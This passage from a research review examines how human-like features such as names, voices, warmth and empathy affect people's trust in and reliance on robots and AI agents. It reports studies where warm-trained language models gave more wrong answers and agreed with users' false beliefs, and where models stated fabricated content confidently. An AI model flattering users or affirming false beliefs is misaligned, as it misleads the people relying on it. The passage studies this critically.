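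The second step has the strongest support, since Roesler and colleagues found that human-like design tended to increase both trust and acceptance. But this result links the design directly to people's attitudes and doesn't show that people trusted or accepted the robots because they seemed human. People might welcome a robot that speaks, for example, simply because it leaves their eyes free for other work.

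The evidence for the third step is weak. Roesler and colleagues found no clear benefit for task performance. Greater acceptance does not necessarily improve performance, because people may use a robot more both where it succeeds and where it fails, as in the earlier patrol example.

Averages of this kind also combine features that matter for the task with features that don't. If a robot points at a tripwire, its human-like gesture shows the patrol where to look, but a smile painted on the same robot gives them no information. The smile might be relevant on a robot that welcomes hospital visitors, because putting people at ease is part of that job. An average across both kinds of feature will probably understate the effect of a useful gesture and overstate the value of decoration. Designers should therefore consider what a feature contributes to the task before how human it looks.

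Roesler and colleagues also left out studies of the uncanny valley, the idea that people find almost-human machines disturbing. Their averages are therefore little evidence about robots that could pass for human at a glance, and a designer can't conclude from them that a more realistic face is always better.

### Servants, collaborators and substitutes

Other meta-analyses show how the effect varies with the kind of feature and the machine's role. Xu and colleagues pooled 44 studies of trust with 4,147 participants, using a broad definition of a social robot that could include virtual agents. The average correlation between human-like features and trust was between 0.14 and 0.17, which they describe as small. This corresponds to a standardized difference of roughly 0.28 to 0.35 between two equal-sized groups.

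The size of the effect varied between features. The ranges below arise because some studies reported only that a result was not significant. The lower figure counts those results as zero, and the higher one leaves them out.

| Feature | Typical comparison | Correlation with trust |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Human-like or machine-like shape | 0.10 to 0.12 |
| Voice | Human or synthetic | 0.13 |
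| Face | With or without eye gaze | 0.17 to 0.28 |
| Movement | Smooth or not smooth | 0.20 to 0.31 |
| Language | Human-like wording or not | 0.22 |

A human-like shape had the weakest effect on trust. Xu and colleagues suggest that some people may have found the robots uncanny, that the novelty may have worn off, or that people see machine-like machines as objective. Human-like movement had a stronger effect, which may be because people value being able to predict a robot, or because smooth movement looks like good engineering. Xu and colleagues excluded studies that measured trust through behaviour, so these figures don't show whether people relied on the robots more.

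A more recent meta-analysis, *The Impact of Anthropomorphism in Artificial Intelligence Agents on Human-Agent Trust* (Zhou, Zhao and Zhao, 2025), pooled 62 studies with 18,878 participants and found a moderate positive correlation overall between human-like features and trust. The correlation was stronger when the machine was a servant than when it was a collaborator. It was also stronger for agents without a physical body, for remote interaction, and outside organisational work settings, although a human-like voice mattered more in those settings than outside them.

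In all these comparisons except the one about voice, human-likeness has a weaker effect in conditions like those of a patrol working beside a robot. This may be because people who work closely with a machine can see how well it performs and have less need to judge it by its manner. But the studies being compared may also differ in other ways, and at least one of the comparisons is in doubt. Xu and colleagues found larger effects on trust when the robot was physically present, which seems to conflict with the finding that human-likeness matters more for agents without a body.

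Acceptance can also mean different things. In *From Tools to Agents*, Li, Lai and Wang (2025) pooled 287 effect sizes from more than 119,000 people. They define acceptance as a favourable response to AI as a substitute for a human in a task, so their results apply more directly to a customer offered an AI adviser than to a soldier whose team gains a robot. They found a small and decreasing reluctance to accept AI. Human-likeness significantly influenced acceptance, as did the system's capability, role and range of expertise.

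Li and colleagues distinguish between accepting AI as a tool and as an agent. People judge a tool mainly by its benefits and drawbacks, while they respond to an agent partly as they would to a person. According to research they cite, seeing AI as an agent makes people more averse to betrayal and leads them to hold the system to a higher standard of trust. If a voice and a name lead the office group to think of its invoice agent as a colleague, the group may accept it sooner but also expect more of it.

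### A self-driving car called Iris

Waytz and colleagues used a driving simulator to test, with 100 people, whether a machine is trusted more when it seems to have a mind. One group drove an ordinary car. A second group had a car that could control its own steering and speed, while an experimenter explained its features and what was about to happen. A third group had the same self-driving car, but it was called Iris, was presented as female, and gave much the same explanations in a recorded human voice.

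After a six-minute drive, participants rated the car. During a second drive, another vehicle pulled out and hit their car. Waytz and colleagues had designed the crash to be almost unavoidable and clearly the other driver's fault. They measured participants' heart rates, and independent raters judged from videos how startled each person looked. The table gives average scores. Apart from the ratings of mind and the time spent looking away, the scores are standardized, so zero is about the average for all participants.

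| Measure | Ordinary car | Self-driving car | Iris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent mind (0–10) | 2.63 | 5.86 | 7.30 |
| Stated trust | −0.60 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Calmness in the crash | −0.23 | −0.35 | 0.39 |
| Blame for the car and its makers | −0.60 | 0.47 | 0.11 |
| Time spent looking away | 0.1% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

Participants attributed more of a mind to Iris than to the unnamed self-driving car. They also trusted Iris more, by 0.48 standard deviations, on a measure that combined stated trust with calmness. Participants with Iris were significantly calmer in the crash (a difference of 0.68), but neither their stated trust nor their liking for the car was significantly higher.

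Calmness is a reasonable sign of trust as an attitude, but it doesn't measure reliance. The closest measure of reliance in this experiment is how much people stopped watching the road, which was almost the same with Iris as with the unnamed car. Both groups looked away so little that the drive may have been too short or too novel to show a difference. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a voice and a name can put people more at ease, but it doesn't show that they make people rely on a car more.

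The evidence that the car's apparent mind increased trust is also weaker than it looks. Participants rated the car's mind by saying how smart it was and how well it could sense its surroundings, anticipate events and plan a route. These are close to questions about competence, so we would expect the answers to be related to trust. The analysis that linked mind to trust also included the ordinary car, so some of the link must come from the difference between a car that drives itself and one that doesn't, which is unrelated to names or voices.

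Participants blamed Iris and its makers for the crash 0.44 standard deviations less than they blamed the unnamed self-driving car and its makers. Their judgement of Iris was more accurate, because the other driver was at fault. This result doesn't show how people would respond if the car had made the mistake. The added trust is harder to assess, because Waytz and colleagues did not compare trust with the car's actual safety. Iris drove no better than the unnamed car, so the voice improved participants' calibration if they had been undertrusting the unnamed car, but worsened it if they had been trusting that car about right.

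### Higher stated trust without more reliance

*More Human-Likeness, More Trust?* (2019), by Kulms and Kopp, describes an experiment in which participants worked towards a joint goal with a partner who gave them advice. The partner appeared as a computer, a virtual character or a human. Participants said they trusted the more human-like partners more, but they were no more likely to follow their advice. Only the quality of the advice affected whether participants followed it.

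Participants' reliance followed the quality of the advice, whatever the partner looked like, which is close to what a team should want. But anyone who had tested the designs only with a questionnaire would have concluded that human-likeness made people depend on the partner more.

The two experiments may have produced different results because participants in the advice experiment repeatedly saw how good the advice was, and could rely on that instead of the partner's appearance. A driver in a sudden crash has no time to weigh evidence, so a reassuring voice may have more influence. The experiments differ in too many other ways to test this explanation. Varying the amount of evidence within a single experiment would be worthwhile, because many teams have to depend on a machine before they have seen much of its work.

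Human-like features may still interact with reliability. In *Human or Machine?*, Bailey (2025) studied people who made decisions with an AI teammate and a human one. Human-like design could increase trust in the AI, depending on how reliable the AI was, and Bailey warns that people may trust an unreliable system too much when it has human-like cues. A team therefore can't assume that its members will always judge a machine by the quality of its work rather than by its manner.

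### The uncanny valley

In 1970, the roboticist Masahiro Mori suggested that making a robot more human-like increases people's affinity for it only up to a point. A toy robot with a face appeals more than an industrial arm, but a robot that looks almost human, with silicone skin and a slightly wrong smile, seems eerie. If it became indistinguishable from a person, affinity would rise again. Mori called the dip in his graph of affinity against human-likeness the "uncanny valley". He expected movement to deepen it, so a moving android would be more disturbing than a still one. He based the graph on personal experience and conjecture rather than data.

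Researchers have proposed many explanations for why almost-human robots seem eerie. Such a robot might be hard to classify as a person or a machine. It might combine human features with inhuman ones, such as realistic skin and lifeless eyes, or lead people to expect human behaviour that it can't deliver. It might also trigger an instinct to avoid disease. These explanations would call for different remedies. If mismatched features are the problem, for example, a designer could make a robot less eerie by making its eyes more realistic or its skin less realistic.

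Two meta-analyses of Mori's idea reached results that seem contradictory at first. *A Meta-analysis of the Uncanny Valley's Independent and Dependent Variables* (Diel, Weigelt and MacDorman, 2021) pooled 247 effect sizes from 72 studies and found a large average effect of 1.01 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.80 to 1.22). Mara and colleagues pooled 49 studies with 3,556 participants and could neither confirm nor reject the uncanny valley.

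The studies used very different material. Diel and colleagues included computer-generated characters, images that morph from a robot's face into a person's, and photographs of faces with distorted features, which produced the largest effect. Mara and colleagues included only real robots, or photographs and videos of them, and hardly any of these seemed very human. No robot's average human-likeness score exceeded 4.14 on a scale from 1 to 5, and half were below about 2.6. Likeability rose with human-likeness, then levelled off about three-quarters of the way up the scale. If there is an uncanny valley, it occurs mostly at levels of human-likeness above those of the robots in these studies.

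The large effect that Diel and colleagues found may also be overstated. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which can happen when journals favour significant results. When Diel and colleagues removed the least precise 27% of the effects, the average fell to 0.68.

There is good evidence for an uncanny valley, a dip in people's affinity for almost-human figures, at least with the pictures and characters in these studies. People preferred less human-like figures to almost-human ones by 0.64 standard deviations. They also preferred real or fully human-looking figures to almost-human ones, by 1.34 standard deviations, but this is weaker evidence for a dip because the same preference would exist if affinity simply rose with human likeness.

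It is less certain that the uncanny valley matters for teamwork. Only one paper in this meta-analysis involved real-life encounters, and it found no significant effect. The valley affected ratings of trust, but it did not significantly affect how much money people entrusted to a robot in an investment game. People may therefore find an android creepy and still trust it with money. Teammates would also spend far longer with a robot than participants spend looking at a photograph, and over that time the eeriness might fade or become harder to tolerate.

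Mara and colleagues found no support for Mori's idea about movement. People rated moving robots as more human-like than still ones, but no more or less likeable. They also rated robots that talked or made sounds as more likeable than silent ones, though not significantly more human-like. Designers who want people to like a robot may therefore do better to give it speech or sounds than to make it look more like a person.

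### Soldiers and their bomb-disposal robots

Most of these experiments last minutes, but some soldiers work with the same robot for months and depend on it to keep them alive. For *The Quiet Professional*, Carpenter (2013) interviewed 23 US military bomb-disposal personnel about the robots they used to inspect and disarm explosives. The robots were largely remote-controlled and looked nothing like people, so by the definition used at the start they were closer to tools than teammates.

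Many soldiers still named their robots. One team called its robot Elly, and its operator would coax her through delicate jobs with "C'mon honey". Another robot was called Fido because its operator looked after it like a dog. A team that often slept in its truck named its robot Danielle so that the youngest member would have a woman to cuddle at night. In one interviewee's experience, single men's robots were female and married men's were male. Naming seemed more common in younger teams and with robots people had used for a long time. Much of this fits the theory that people see human traits in things partly because they want company, though the soldiers also found the naming funny.

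Some soldiers were upset when they lost a robot. One described anger, some melancholy and relief that the bomb had destroyed the robot and not him, and ended with "Poor little fella". Another said he felt a sense of loss, but nowhere near what he would feel if a friend were wounded. After a colleague's robot blew up, somebody put up a sign outside with the colleague's name and a message, written as if by the robot, asking why he had killed it. PBS's *Empathy for Military Robots Could Affect Outcomes on the Battlefield* mentions a Reddit user's report that one robot received a 21-gun salute, but this is an anecdote and not one of Carpenter's findings.

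The same group of soldiers insisted that robots were tools and often had little confidence in them. They described robots that lost contact with the operator, ran out of battery or spun in circles for no apparent reason. One said that if his team felt anything towards its robot, it was anger and frustration. Soldiers who called robots family and those who complained about them agreed that a robot should go into danger before a person.

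### Whether attachment is trust

Attachment is a bond with a particular thing that makes losing it painful, whereas trust is the expectation that the thing will help. Someone can be fond of an old car without expecting it to start. A soldier can also trust a new replacement robot because the model has a good record, yet feel no loss if it is destroyed.

Some of the apparent attachment in the interviews is familiarity with a particular machine. Elly's operator said that every robot has quirks, such as looser or tighter controls, and that if he lost one he had used for four months, he would have to learn a new robot. His preference for the familiar robot would make sense even without affection, because he could better predict what it would do.

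Attachment can also result from reliance rather than cause it. One soldier said that affection grew as a robot did more of the work that could have killed or injured him. He came to see something human in the robot after it had been useful for a long time. This is close to the reverse of the order that the acceptance argument assumes, in which people first see a machine as human, then accept it, and then work well with it. If his experience is common, designers who add a name and a face to create the bond in advance may be copying a by-product of good teamwork.

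The main danger of attachment for a bomb-disposal team is that operators could rely on the robot too little. An operator who can't bear to lose Elly might walk up to a suspicious package himself instead of sending her. Carpenter's interviewees said danger to a robot did not affect their decisions. They may be right, but they also described setting emotions aside as part of the job, so they might not notice such an influence or might be reluctant to admit it. The soldier mentioned earlier who ran through machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot shows that the risk isn't purely theoretical.

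Researchers could separate attachment from trust by asking operators to predict how often a robot will complete a task, both before they name it and after several months of working with it, and comparing the predictions with the robot's record. If operators expect more successes from a named robot than its record supports, attachment has led to overtrust. If their predictions stay accurate but they still keep the robot out of danger, the problem is attachment alone, and better information about the robot's reliability won't solve it.

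## Human-like language and unearned trust

Soldiers attributed personalities to their bomb-disposal robots over months of working with them. A designer can give a language-based agent a personality from the start with a few lines of instructions on how to talk, which makes it easy to build an agent that people trust more than its performance justifies. In experiments, a human-like manner usually makes an agent seem more human, but its effect on trust is smaller and less consistent.

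### Cues that need no body

An agent without a face or limbs can still seem human through its words, name and voice. The table gives invented examples of how the office group's invoice agent might use each cue.

| Cue | Plain version | Human-like version |
|---|---|---|
| First-person speech | "Match found: order 212" | "I've matched this to order 212" |
| Name | "Invoice agent" | "Sam" |
| Warmth | "Two invoices need approval" | "Good morning! Just two for you to approve today" |
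| Expressed empathy | "Payments due today: 14" | "I know month-end is stressful. There are 14 payments due today" |
| Humour | "Duplicate invoice from the stationery supplier" | "The stationery supplier sent this twice. They must really love paper" |
| Voice | Flat synthetic speech | Natural speech with varied intonation |

Text can also include nonverbal cues, such as emojis or the moving dots that suggest someone is typing. *Texting with Human-like Conversational Agents* reports that these cues made an agent seem less human when used alone, but more human when the agent also had verbal cues or a human identity.

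DeVrio, Cheng and Egede (2025) point out in *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* that all language is fundamentally human. Every version of the agent's messages therefore has some human-like features. For this reason, experiments compare more human-like language with less human-like language.

### Warmth, competence and empathy set by prompt

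*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that varied a chatbot's manner by changing the instructions given to the underlying model, Google's Gemini 2.0. Each of the 115 participants had 18 exchanges with the chatbot on one of four topics (biology, US history, healthy living or relationships). For 58 participants, the instructions varied the chatbot's warmth and competence. For the other 57, they varied its cognitive empathy (understanding someone's point of view) and affective empathy (sharing their feelings). Each quality had a minimal, medium and maximal level, and every participant experienced all nine combinations of the two qualities in their group. Participants rated the chatbot on seven-point scales after every two exchanges.

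The table shows how much the average ratings rose between the minimal and maximal levels.

| Quality | Trust | Perceived human-likeness |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | 2.31 | No significant change |
| Warmth | 0.60 | 1.31 |
| Cognitive empathy | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Affective empathy | No significant change | 0.49 |

Competence affected trust almost four times as much as warmth did, but only warmth made the chatbot seem significantly more human. Most of the gains came between the minimal and medium levels, so making a polite agent effusive would probably add little trust.

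A friendly manner seemed to increase trust in an incompetent chatbot about as much as in a competent one. Warmth and competence did not interact significantly in their effects on trust, although an experiment of this size could have missed a modest difference. Kadambi and colleagues say in their discussion that high warmth without competence made the chatbot seem less human, but the two did not interact significantly in their effects on human-likeness either.

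The effect of competence is hard to interpret because the researchers did not check whether the more "competent" chatbot gave more accurate answers. Its instructions linked competence to confidence as well as skill, so participants may have been responding partly to a confident tone. The instructions also listed trustworthiness and sincerity as aspects of warmth, which is close to asking the chatbot to sound trustworthy. Maximum warmth also raised competence ratings by 0.40 points.

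Participants came from a university's research pool and the surrounding area, and their average age was 21. They encountered very different versions of the chatbot in quick succession, which may have made them notice its manner more than someone who works with a single agent would. They rated their trust with a single question and had no advice to accept or reject, so the experiment doesn't show whether warmth affects reliance.

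### A financial adviser called David

Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, tested human-like cues on a larger scale. They had 1,256 people ask a simulated AI adviser how to invest their savings. The adviser was shown with either a computer image or a photograph of a person, was named either "bot#156" or "David", and used either a machine-like or a friendly, conversational style. Each participant saw one of the eight combinations.

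The conversational style raised perceived human-likeness by 0.29 points on a seven-point scale. The photograph raised it by 0.20 points, a borderline result, and the name by only 0.01. The adviser with all three human-like cues scored 0.57 points higher than the one with none, but differences among the eight designs accounted for only 1.6% of the variation in how human the adviser seemed.

The cues had no significant effect on trust, alone or in combination. Yet participants who found the adviser more human trusted it more. Perceived human-likeness correlated at 0.39 with cognitive trust, which is confidence in the adviser's competence, and at 0.59 with affective trust, which is based on its apparent warmth and goodwill.

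These correlations don't show that designers can increase trust by adding human-like cues. As in the experiment with Pepper, Reani and colleagues controlled which design people saw but not how human it seemed to them, so trusting a design may have made it seem more human. Similarly, the employees who call an invoice agent "Sam" may be the ones who trust it most, but making everyone else use the name might not increase their trust.

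The experiment doesn't rule out a small effect, however. In its regression, each extra point of perceived human-likeness was associated with 0.22 points more cognitive trust and 0.40 points more affective trust. Even if human-likeness caused this entire association, the 0.57-point difference in perceived human-likeness between the two extreme designs would raise cognitive trust by only about 0.13 points and affective trust by about 0.23. With about 157 people per design, the experiment could easily have missed effects of that size.

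Participants also rated their own knowledge of finance. Each extra point of perceived human-likeness went with about 0.25 points more cognitive trust among those with low knowledge (one standard deviation below average) and 0.17 points more among those with high knowledge (one standard deviation above). When the direct link to perceived risk is combined with the link through cognitive trust, each extra point of human-likeness went with about 0.05 points less perceived risk among the less knowledgeable but 0.10 points more among the more knowledgeable.

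Reani and colleagues conclude that human-like cues sway experts less. This goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because the analysis was based on how human the adviser seemed rather than on the cues themselves, and the "experts" were people who rated their own knowledge highly. These participants also tended to trust the adviser more overall than other participants did. The results are still a reason to test financial advisers on novices, who may have little to judge an adviser by except its manner.

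### Other evidence from voices, descriptions and chatbots

Haresamudram, Torre and colleagues (2024), in *Talking body*, also found that changing an agent's voice affected how human it seemed but had no significant effect on trust. In their study, 785 people watched a three-minute video of a travel assistant called Otto, which was either a loudspeaker or a robot and had one of four voices, ranging from a robotic one to an ordinary recording of a person. Otto always completed its task, so participants had good evidence of its competence whatever it sounded like.

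Describing a product in human-like terms may not increase trust. *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, 2024) gave 954 people either human-like or plain descriptions of fictitious AI systems and found no overall difference in trust.

The effect may depend on who is using the agent and what they want from it. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) found that a more human-like chatbot seemed more human in every country they sampled, but a design that increased trust in one country could reduce it in another. Patients may respond more to empathy than investors do. *Eye-Tracked Visual Attention to Anthropomorphic Appearance and Empathic Responses* cites experimental research in which expressions of empathy made a medical chatbot seem warmer, which increased people's trust in it and their intention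 to use it.

*The effects of human-like social cues on social responses* (Klein, 2025) is a meta-analysis of studies on text-based agents. Social responses are a broader category than trust, so an average effect on them would not by itself show that human-like cues make people trust an agent more or rely on it.

### The unearned-trust argument

The objection to giving agents a friendly manner can be set out as an argument:

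1. A designer can make an agent friendlier without making its work any better.
2. People may trust a friendlier agent more.
3. Trust that rises while the agent's work stays the same becomes less accurate.
4. Therefore, a friendlier manner can make trust less accurate.

There is good evidence that friendliness does not improve an agent's work, and some evidence that it makes the work worse. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five language models on replies rewritten in a warmer style with the same content. On questions about facts, medicine and conspiracy theories, the warm models' error rate was on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals'. The gap was 11 points when users stated a false belief. Two models trained to be cold did about as well as the originals or better, so retraining alone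 doesn't explain the extra errors.

These models are now old, and instructing a model to be warm had smaller and less consistent effects than training it to be warm. The version published in *Nature*, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), has a more cautious title. Still, a designer can't assume that changing an agent's manner will leave its answers unchanged.

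The evidence that friendliness increases trust is mixed. Kadambi and colleagues found a modest effect on ratings, while Reani and colleagues found none from a set of cues that included a friendly style. In the clearest example of unearned trust, an experiment by Takayanagi and colleagues, people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more even though its guidance was objectively worse.

In *The Decision to Verify*, which cites that experiment, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) measured reliance as well. They had 199 people answer six difficult multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot and, if they wanted, web search. The chatbot was right on three questions, so agreeing with it was a poor strategy. The researchers rewrote neutral answers in a warm style, with emojis and the opening "Amazing question!", but kept the content the same.

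The warm style roughly doubled the odds that participants would choose the chatbot's answer when it was wrong (p = 0.030). It increased the odds almost as much when the answer was right, though this result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). The two estimates are so close (0.72 and 0.66 on the logarithmic scale used in the analysis) that they look more like a general increase in agreement, although Yazan and colleagues emphasise the effect on wrong answers. Warmth had no significant effect on participants' accuracy or on whether they consulted other sources. The difference in manner was also modest, with participants rating the neutral chatbot 4.8 out of 7 for warmth and the warm one 5.7.

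The same researchers found no such increase in a larger experiment. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, asked 407 people to decide whether a fictional city should approve a budget that experts recommended for a flood barrier. An AI assistant then argued against the experts. Between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the budget changed their minds, and neither a warm tone nor references to the participant's background made a significant difference to trust or to the final decision. When the assistant made no personal references, a warm tone made it less effective at reducing confidence in the experts, by about seven points on a 100-point scale. People may therefore rely heavily on an AI assistant even when it uses neither a warm tone nor personal references.

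Although trust gained through human-like language may be less accurate, more trust of any kind can help a team that undertrusts a good agent. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an example with more detailed interfaces rather than friendlier ones. The AI's advice was right 75% of the time. Participants with a more detailed interface followed 77.4% of its correct advice and rejected 35.4% of its wrong advice, compared with 67.8% and 43.8% for those with a simpler one. They were no better at telling good advice from bad, but they responded correctly in about 67% of cases, compared with about 62% for the other group.

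The objection is stronger if it concerns the specificity of trust rather than its overall level. A friendly tone that accompanies every answer can't help a colleague decide which invoices to recheck. The same tone would also have increased trust in a worse agent, so the added trust is unearned even when it brings overall trust closer to what the agent deserves.

### Human-like cues that carry information

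Defenders of human-like language can reply that some of it tells people something useful. Suppose that out of every 100 invoices, the invoice agent gets ten wrong and says "I'm not sure about this one" about 20. If it is well calibrated, those 20 might include eight of the ten errors. Colleagues could then catch most of the mistakes by rechecking only a fifth of the invoices. If the agent expressed doubt at random, the same amount of checking would catch about two. The agent would sound the same either way, so colleagues need to compare its warnings with its actual errors to judge whether the warnings are useful.

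*Personalized to Persuade* cites a study of an AI search engine in which first-person expressions of uncertainty lowered both people's intention to trust it and their agreement with its answers. Whether this improves decisions depends on whether the uncertain answers are actually worse. However, *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) warns that language models can present fabricated content in the same fluent and often confident language as facts, which makes errors hard to detect.

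Some expressions of empathy may be informative too. If the invoice agent writes, "You want this paid by Friday so that deliveries don't stop, is that right?", its colleague can check whether the agent has understood the request. The colleague can't tell this from "That sounds really stressful." This could be why cognitive empathy increased trust in the experiment by Kadambi and colleagues while affective empathy did not.

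This reply justifies particular messages rather than a human-like manner in general. A "low confidence" label could flag the same 20 invoices as "I'm not sure about this one". The human phrasing is better only if people notice it more easily or understand it better.

### Friendliness as a way to overcome disuse

Another reply is that a friendly manner can lead people to use a reliable system. Suppose colleagues who match invoices by hand are right 90% of the time, and making the agent friendlier would increase the share of invoices they give it from 40% to 80%.

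| Agent's accuracy | Group's accuracy with a plain agent | Group's accuracy with a friendly agent |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 92% | 94% |
| 80% | 86% | 82% |
| 95% when plain, 88% when friendly | 92% | 88.4% |

As in the patrol example, more reliance on the machine helps only if it is the better performer. The last row shows the result if friendliness lowers the agent's accuracy by seven percentage points, close to the average drop that Ibrahim and colleagues found. The group should then avoid an agent that would otherwise be worth using.

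The reply therefore works only if someone has established that the friendly version is sound. A team with that evidence could also show it to reluctant colleagues, giving them a better reason than friendliness to use the agent. Friendliness might still help people who find the software intimidating or tedious, and they could then learn from experience how good it is. But greater use does not by itself mean better results. Qin (2025) notes in a meta-analysis of how health chatbots communicate that few studies have measured effects on health itself.

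### An experiment to separate these views

Researchers could test these views together by independently varying an agent's manner, accuracy and expressions of doubt. Office workers could process invoices for several weeks with an agent that is right either 95% or 80% of the time and has either a plain or a friendly manner. The agent could flag doubtful matches with a label, flag them with a first-person remark, or not flag them at all. Each worker would use one of the 12 resulting versions and would be free to match any invoice by hand. To keep the content identical, the researchers would write each answer once and change only its style, as Yazan and colleagues did.

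They would need to record how often workers use the agent, accept its correct matches and accept its wrong ones.

| View | Predicted result |
|---|---|
| Friendliness produces unearned trust | Workers accept more correct and more wrong matches from the friendly agent, whether it is right 95% or 80% of the time |
| Human-like cues carry information | Workers reject more wrong matches without rejecting many more correct ones, and a first-person remark works better than a label |
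| Friendliness gets sound systems used | Workers use the accurate agent more when it is friendly, but stop using the inaccurate one as they see it fail |

*The Decision to Verify* comes close to this design because it varied warmth and correctness separately. But every participant had a chatbot that was right half the time, and its answers appeared on the screen automatically. The experiment therefore could not show whether warmth makes people more likely to use a good agent, or whether experience with a bad agent weakens the effect of its warmth.

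The main practical difficulty would be that errors are rare. A worker who processed 100 invoices with the more accurate agent would see only about five wrong matches, so the researchers would need many workers, or several thousand invoices in each group, to measure reliably how often workers accept a wrong match because the agent is friendly.

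## Human-like machines after a mistake

A human name or friendly manner may matter most after a machine makes a mistake, when its teammates must decide whether to keep relying on it. In experiments published in 2016, people lost trust more slowly in human-like advisers, but later studies have mostly found little or no such effect. Apologies and explanations can restore some trust, whether or not the machine is reliable enough to justify it.

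### Forgiveness or disappointment

One prediction is that people will forgive a human-like machine as they would a colleague. Users expect people to make mistakes, but some expect machines to be perfect. If the office group thinks of its invoice agent as "Sam", a wrong match may seem like an ordinary slip and reduce the group's trust only slightly.

The opposite prediction is that human-likeness raises expectations, which makes failure more disappointing. Kox (2025) warns in *Maintaining Human-AI Trust* that human-like cues can lead people to credit an agent with intelligence or emotional understanding that it lacks. On this view, colleagues who believe that Sam understands their suppliers will be more disappointed when it pays a supplier twice.

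Both predictions assume that more surprising failures damage trust more. They differ on what people expect, and the evidence on that is mixed. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, Kox, Hennekens and colleagues cite research in which people initially expected more of machines than of humans, a study in which people overestimated the human, and another that found no difference.

Both predictions could also be right, but about different kinds of error. People may expect a human colleague to be less accurate than a computer but have more common sense. They might then forgive Sam for misreading a smudged figure, but be appalled if it paid the same invoice 40 times.

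### Advisers that gradually get worse

The main evidence that people are more forgiving of human-like machines comes from three experiments in *Almost Human* (de Visser, Monfort and colleagues, 2016). Participants received advice from a computer, an avatar (a virtual character) or a human, and the advice gradually became less reliable. Trust held up better when the adviser was more human-like, an effect de Visser and colleagues call trust resilience. Greater uncertainty magnified the effect, which fits the idea that a machine's manner matters more when people have little else to judge it by. When the advisers also tried to repair trust in a human-like way, the differences between them largely disappeared.

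This resilience may partly reflect lower initial trust in the human-like agents. Cohen, Demir and colleagues write in *The Dynamics of Trust and Verbal Anthropmorphism in Human-Autonomy Teaming* that participants in these experiments initially trusted the less human-looking agents more. Suppose trust in the computer falls from 9 to 4 on a ten-point scale, while trust in the avatar falls from 7 to 4. The avatar has lost less trust, but participants now trust the two equally.

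Hapsari, Stemler and Pieschl (2024), in *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents*, replicated the experiment with 60 people who guessed the meanings of 96 foreign words. For each word, participants guessed alone, saw an agent's recommendation, rated their trust and gave a final answer. Everyone worked with four agents: a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer. The agents' accuracy fell from 100% to 67.5%, then 50% and finally 0%. Trust declined differently across agents, but Hapsari and colleagues found little evidence that it was resilient for any of them.

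The replication also made the advice less accurate over time, but used a vocabulary task and a wider range of agents. If the researchers divided the words equally, participants saw each agent at each level of accuracy for only six words. That is enough to notice an adviser that is always wrong, but too few to reliably tell 67.5% accuracy from 50%. People who had seen one agent get worse may also have expected the next to do the same, whatever it looked like. These features of the design could have hidden a real effect. Still, designers can't count on a benefit that may disappear when the task or the set of agents changes.

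A machine may also seem less human as its failures accumulate. Cohen and colleagues had 22 pairs of participants operate a simulated drone with a "synthetic" pilot, actually a trained experimenter with a restricted vocabulary. Over ten 40-minute missions, the pilot repeatedly behaved abnormally, for example by giving its crewmates wrong information. The photographers, who interacted with it more than the navigators did, trusted it less by the end. Crews also sent fewer messages that treated the pilot as a person, such as those calling it "he" or saying "please", in the eighth and ninth missions than in the second. They became more common again in the tenth, when a simulated cyber-attack took over the aircraft. These changes are only suggestive, because the overall test found no significant difference between missions. If they are real, the benefits of human-likeness don't last long when a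 machine keeps failing.

### When slow loss of trust does harm

Resilient trust may not have been an advantage in these experiments, because the advisers were getting worse. Suppose a person who is right 60% of the time without help follows an adviser over four equal periods. The table compares an adviser that deteriorates as in the vocabulary experiment with one that has a single bad period and then recovers.

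| Adviser's accuracy in each period | Person's accuracy if they keep following | Person's accuracy if they stop after the second period |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, 67.5%, 50%, 0% | 54.4% | 71.9% |
| 100%, 50%, 100%, 100% | 87.5% | 67.5% |

A patient person loses 17.5 percentage points with the first adviser and gains 20 with the second, but can't tell from a face or a name which kind of adviser they have.

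Kox and colleagues describe a drop in trust after a malfunction as a logical and functional response. In her dissertation, Kox says research on restoring trust is particularly relevant to undertrust.

### Four ways to repair trust

Researchers usually study four verbal strategies for trust repair. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (Esterwood, 2023) links each to a different way of restoring trust. The table adds what the robot in *Do You Still Trust Me?* (Esterwood and Robert) said after picking up the wrong box in a simulated warehouse. The last column suggests when each strategy would make trust more accurate as well as higher.

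| Strategy | What the robot said | How it might restore trust | When it would improve accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apology | "I'm sorry I got the wrong box that time" | People forgive the robot | If they had judged the mistake too harshly |
| Denial | It had picked the correct box, so something else had gone wrong | People blame something else, usually because the robot has misinformed them | If the denial is true |
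| Explanation | "I see, that was the wrong serial number" | People understand what happened | If they can now foresee similar failures |
| Promise | "I'll do better next time and get the right box" | People forget the past and look to the future | If the robot has actually improved |

Kox also distinguishes informational repair, such as an explanation, from affective repair, such as an apology, which appeals to people's feelings. An apology may suit a busy operator because it takes little thought, though its effect may be less stable. The operator also learns nothing from it about when the next failure is likely.

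### Three mistakes in a warehouse

In Esterwood and Robert's simulation, a person and a robot load ten boxes onto a conveyor belt. The robot picks each box, and the person compares the box's serial number with the one on a screen before accepting or rejecting it. The robot picks the wrong box three times and uses the same strategy to repair trust after each mistake.

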